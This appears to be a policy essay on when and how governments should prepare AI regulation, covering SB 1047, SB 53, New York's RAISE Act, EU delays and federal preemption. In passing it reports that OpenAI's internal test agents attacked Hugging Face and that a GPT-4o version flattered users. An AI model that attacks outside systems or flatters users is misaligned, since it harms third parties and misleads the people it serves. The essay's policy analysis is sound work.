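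The fullest case for preparing now is by Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for the moment and build institutions that could regulate competently if the need arose. They start from four assumptions:

- AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did may arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what abilities, benefits and risks it will bring.
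- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity to oversee it.

The proposed measures include hiring experts, testing models, protecting whistleblowers, securing AI companies against theft and requiring companies to report to the government. Taxpayers would pay most of the cost, and AI companies very little.

The fourth assumption shows a gap in Rinehart's argument. A government has a real option to regulate later only if it could then regulate well. In the table, raising the chance of passing a necessary law from 50 to 100 per cent doubles the value of waiting, from $20 billion to $40 billion. People who want to postpone AI laws therefore have a strong reason to fund the officials who would eventually write them.

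Winter and Bullock go further and would have governments spend almost without limit. They argue that a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted is still worthwhile if it might improve the most important invention in history. That reasoning would justify nearly any project with a small chance of helping, so a government cannot use it to choose between projects. A government can instead compare the cost of preparing with the losses that preparing would avoid. In the example, a guaranteed ability to act is worth only $20 billion more than a 50 per cent chance of being able to act. If the later harm were $400 billion instead of $200 billion, the difference would be $45 billion.

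Critics also fear that officials with new powers will want to use them. Bullock (2026) compares this to giving the government a hammer and trusting it not to imagine nails, and admits he cannot promise that nobody will abuse the powers. Winter and Bullock guard against abuse mainly by choosing measures that, for the most part, gather information and compel little else. They also deliberately leave out any large expansion of emergency powers.

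### What different measures do to later choices

AI laws differ greatly in how much they commit a government, and a single statute often combines several kinds of measure.

| Kind of measure | Examples | Effect on later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gathers information | Incident reports, published safety plans, audits | Legislators know more at the next vote, but the harm can continue |
| Acts on a trigger | A duty that begins only when a model shows a certain ability | Costs little until the trigger, but someone has to choose the right one in advance |
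| Expires | A proposed three-year limit on some state AI laws | Makes legislators decide again, but binds them until then |
| Prohibits | The European Union's ban on certain uses of AI | Prevents the harm, and also what people would learn from the use |

Collecting information can take little effort. Winter and Bullock estimate that a federal rule proposed in 2024 would have required about five companies to each send the Commerce Department an email every few months. If the legislators in the example had only an even chance of learning within two years whether the danger is real, a reporting law that raised this chance to 80 per cent would be worth $9 billion, as long as they could act on what they learned.

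The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that a restriction needs a stronger justification when it rests on anticipated harm than when it rests on demonstrated harm. A law that takes effect only when tests show a dangerous ability partly answers this objection, because the test results that trigger the restriction also help justify it. However, the tests have to measure the right thing. OpenAI's trial of a version of GPT-4o that flattered users shows how a test can miss a problem that nobody thought to measure.

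### From SB 1047 to the laws of 2027

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, combined audits and reporting with a prohibition. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and they would have been barred from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

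Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Winter and Bullock think the cost threshold would have been largely obsolete within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure leaves out earlier research, but it was far below the threshold, which the legislature could have changed only by passing a new bill.

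After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report on frontier models, according to Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action*. The experts favored transparency, incident reporting and outside checks. In September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

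The veto of SB 1047 in effect postponed legislation. Within a year, after experts had studied the question, California passed a different law, SB 53. Nobody has identified a disaster in those months that SB 1047 would have prevented, though legislators could not have counted on that when they let the veto stand. The delay did not solve the problem of thresholds. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which DeepSeek's model would not have reached.

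New York followed a similar path. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill in December 2025, and signed the amended text in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a guide to the amended law, lists no such ban among the duties.

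The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also publish a safety plan, follow it and review it every year, and give the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This last duty matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of OpenAI's internal testing, so a law that applied only to released models would not have covered them. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent audits.

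OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach 30 days after discovering it, so a 72-hour reporting deadline would have brought the report forward by 27 days and a 15-day deadline by 15. But the report would have gone to state officials, not Services Australia, and the narrow legal definition of a critical safety incident might not cover such a breach. A deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, though an audit might have.

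### How reversible AI laws have been

Governments have changed or withdrawn several AI measures soon after adopting or proposing them.

| Measure | What happened |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring (2024) | The EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, six days before most were due to start |
| Colorado's AI Act (2024) | The state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect |
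| New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) | The state amended it three months after signing, and nine months before it takes effect |
| Federal reporting rule for large models (proposed 2024) | The government dropped it after President Trump revoked the order behind it |
| Federal restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and a new OpenAI model (June 2026) | Officials lifted them by the end of the month |

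None of these measures became the kind of entrenched rule that Rinehart warns about. But governments changed most of them when laws are easiest to change, before companies had spent much on complying or anyone had come to rely on them. Older laws can last long after they stop being useful. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping. Personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost at once, but Congress has never repealed it.

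New evidence about harm does not seem to have caused most of these changes. The EU acted partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The Trump administration had also reportedly put significant pressure on the EU to loosen its rules, according to The Regulatory Review. Colorado rewrote its law while facing lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The planner in the wild tract model changes course when she learns something. If laws usually change because of lobbying or a new president, their flexibility has little quasi-option value.

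In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed a trigger. The high-risk duties would begin once it confirmed that the standards were ready, or on a final deadline if they were not ready by then. Governments and the European Parliament preferred fixed dates, which let companies know exactly when they must comply but apply whether or not the standards are finished.

Other parts of the EU law are easier to adjust. For example, the Commission can add to the list of high-risk uses without a new law. But Winter and Bullock point out that the core definitions are fixed. The law regulates AI models rather than the companies that make them, so it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one with its own duties.

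The American restrictions of June 2026 were the fastest to be imposed and lifted. According to the legal site Lawfare, the White House set up a voluntary process for companies to share models before release, then less than two weeks later banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the OpenAI model, fearing they would help hackers. Officials reversed both decisions within weeks, so executive action kept the government's options open better than any statute did. But companies could not have known in advance what would trigger or end a ban. Lawfare recommends that the government use the time before the next such threat to hire technical staff.

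### Who may regulate in the meantime

In the United States, a law that stops other legislatures from regulating AI would close the most options. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban because Congress passes few laws (27 in 2023), so it would probably not have reversed the ban or replaced the state laws. Before the federal government had decided on any rules of its own, the ban would have taken away the states' ability to respond.

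Supporters of a single national rule reply that state laws impose costs now. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. In April 2026, Winter and Bullock could still call the worry about conflicting state rules for frontier developers almost purely hypothetical. The worry will be less hypothetical from January 2027, because New York and California set different reporting deadlines and Illinois requires audits. A developer can comply in all three states by meeting the strictest rule on each point, but this gets harder as more states add rules.

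Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a compromise by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who introduced a version of it in July as the FRONTIER Act. That version would bar states from adding their own requirements for developers on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. A limit that expires is much easier to reverse than a permanent one, but three years may still be too long. If a danger would take three years on average to arrive, as in the earlier example about preparing to slow AI, it has a 63 per cent chance of arriving during a three-year limit and a 96 per cent chance during a ten-year limit.

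Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, making the same objection: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." On the same panel, Matt Schruers, who leads the industry group that counted the state bills, warned that inconsistent rules could drive smaller companies out of some states.

The bill may change before Congress votes on it. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. A business group, Leadership Now Project, wants Congress to go further and let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.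 Under Trahan's version, states could add protections as they learned more, but only Congress could remove a federal requirement that proved unnecessary.
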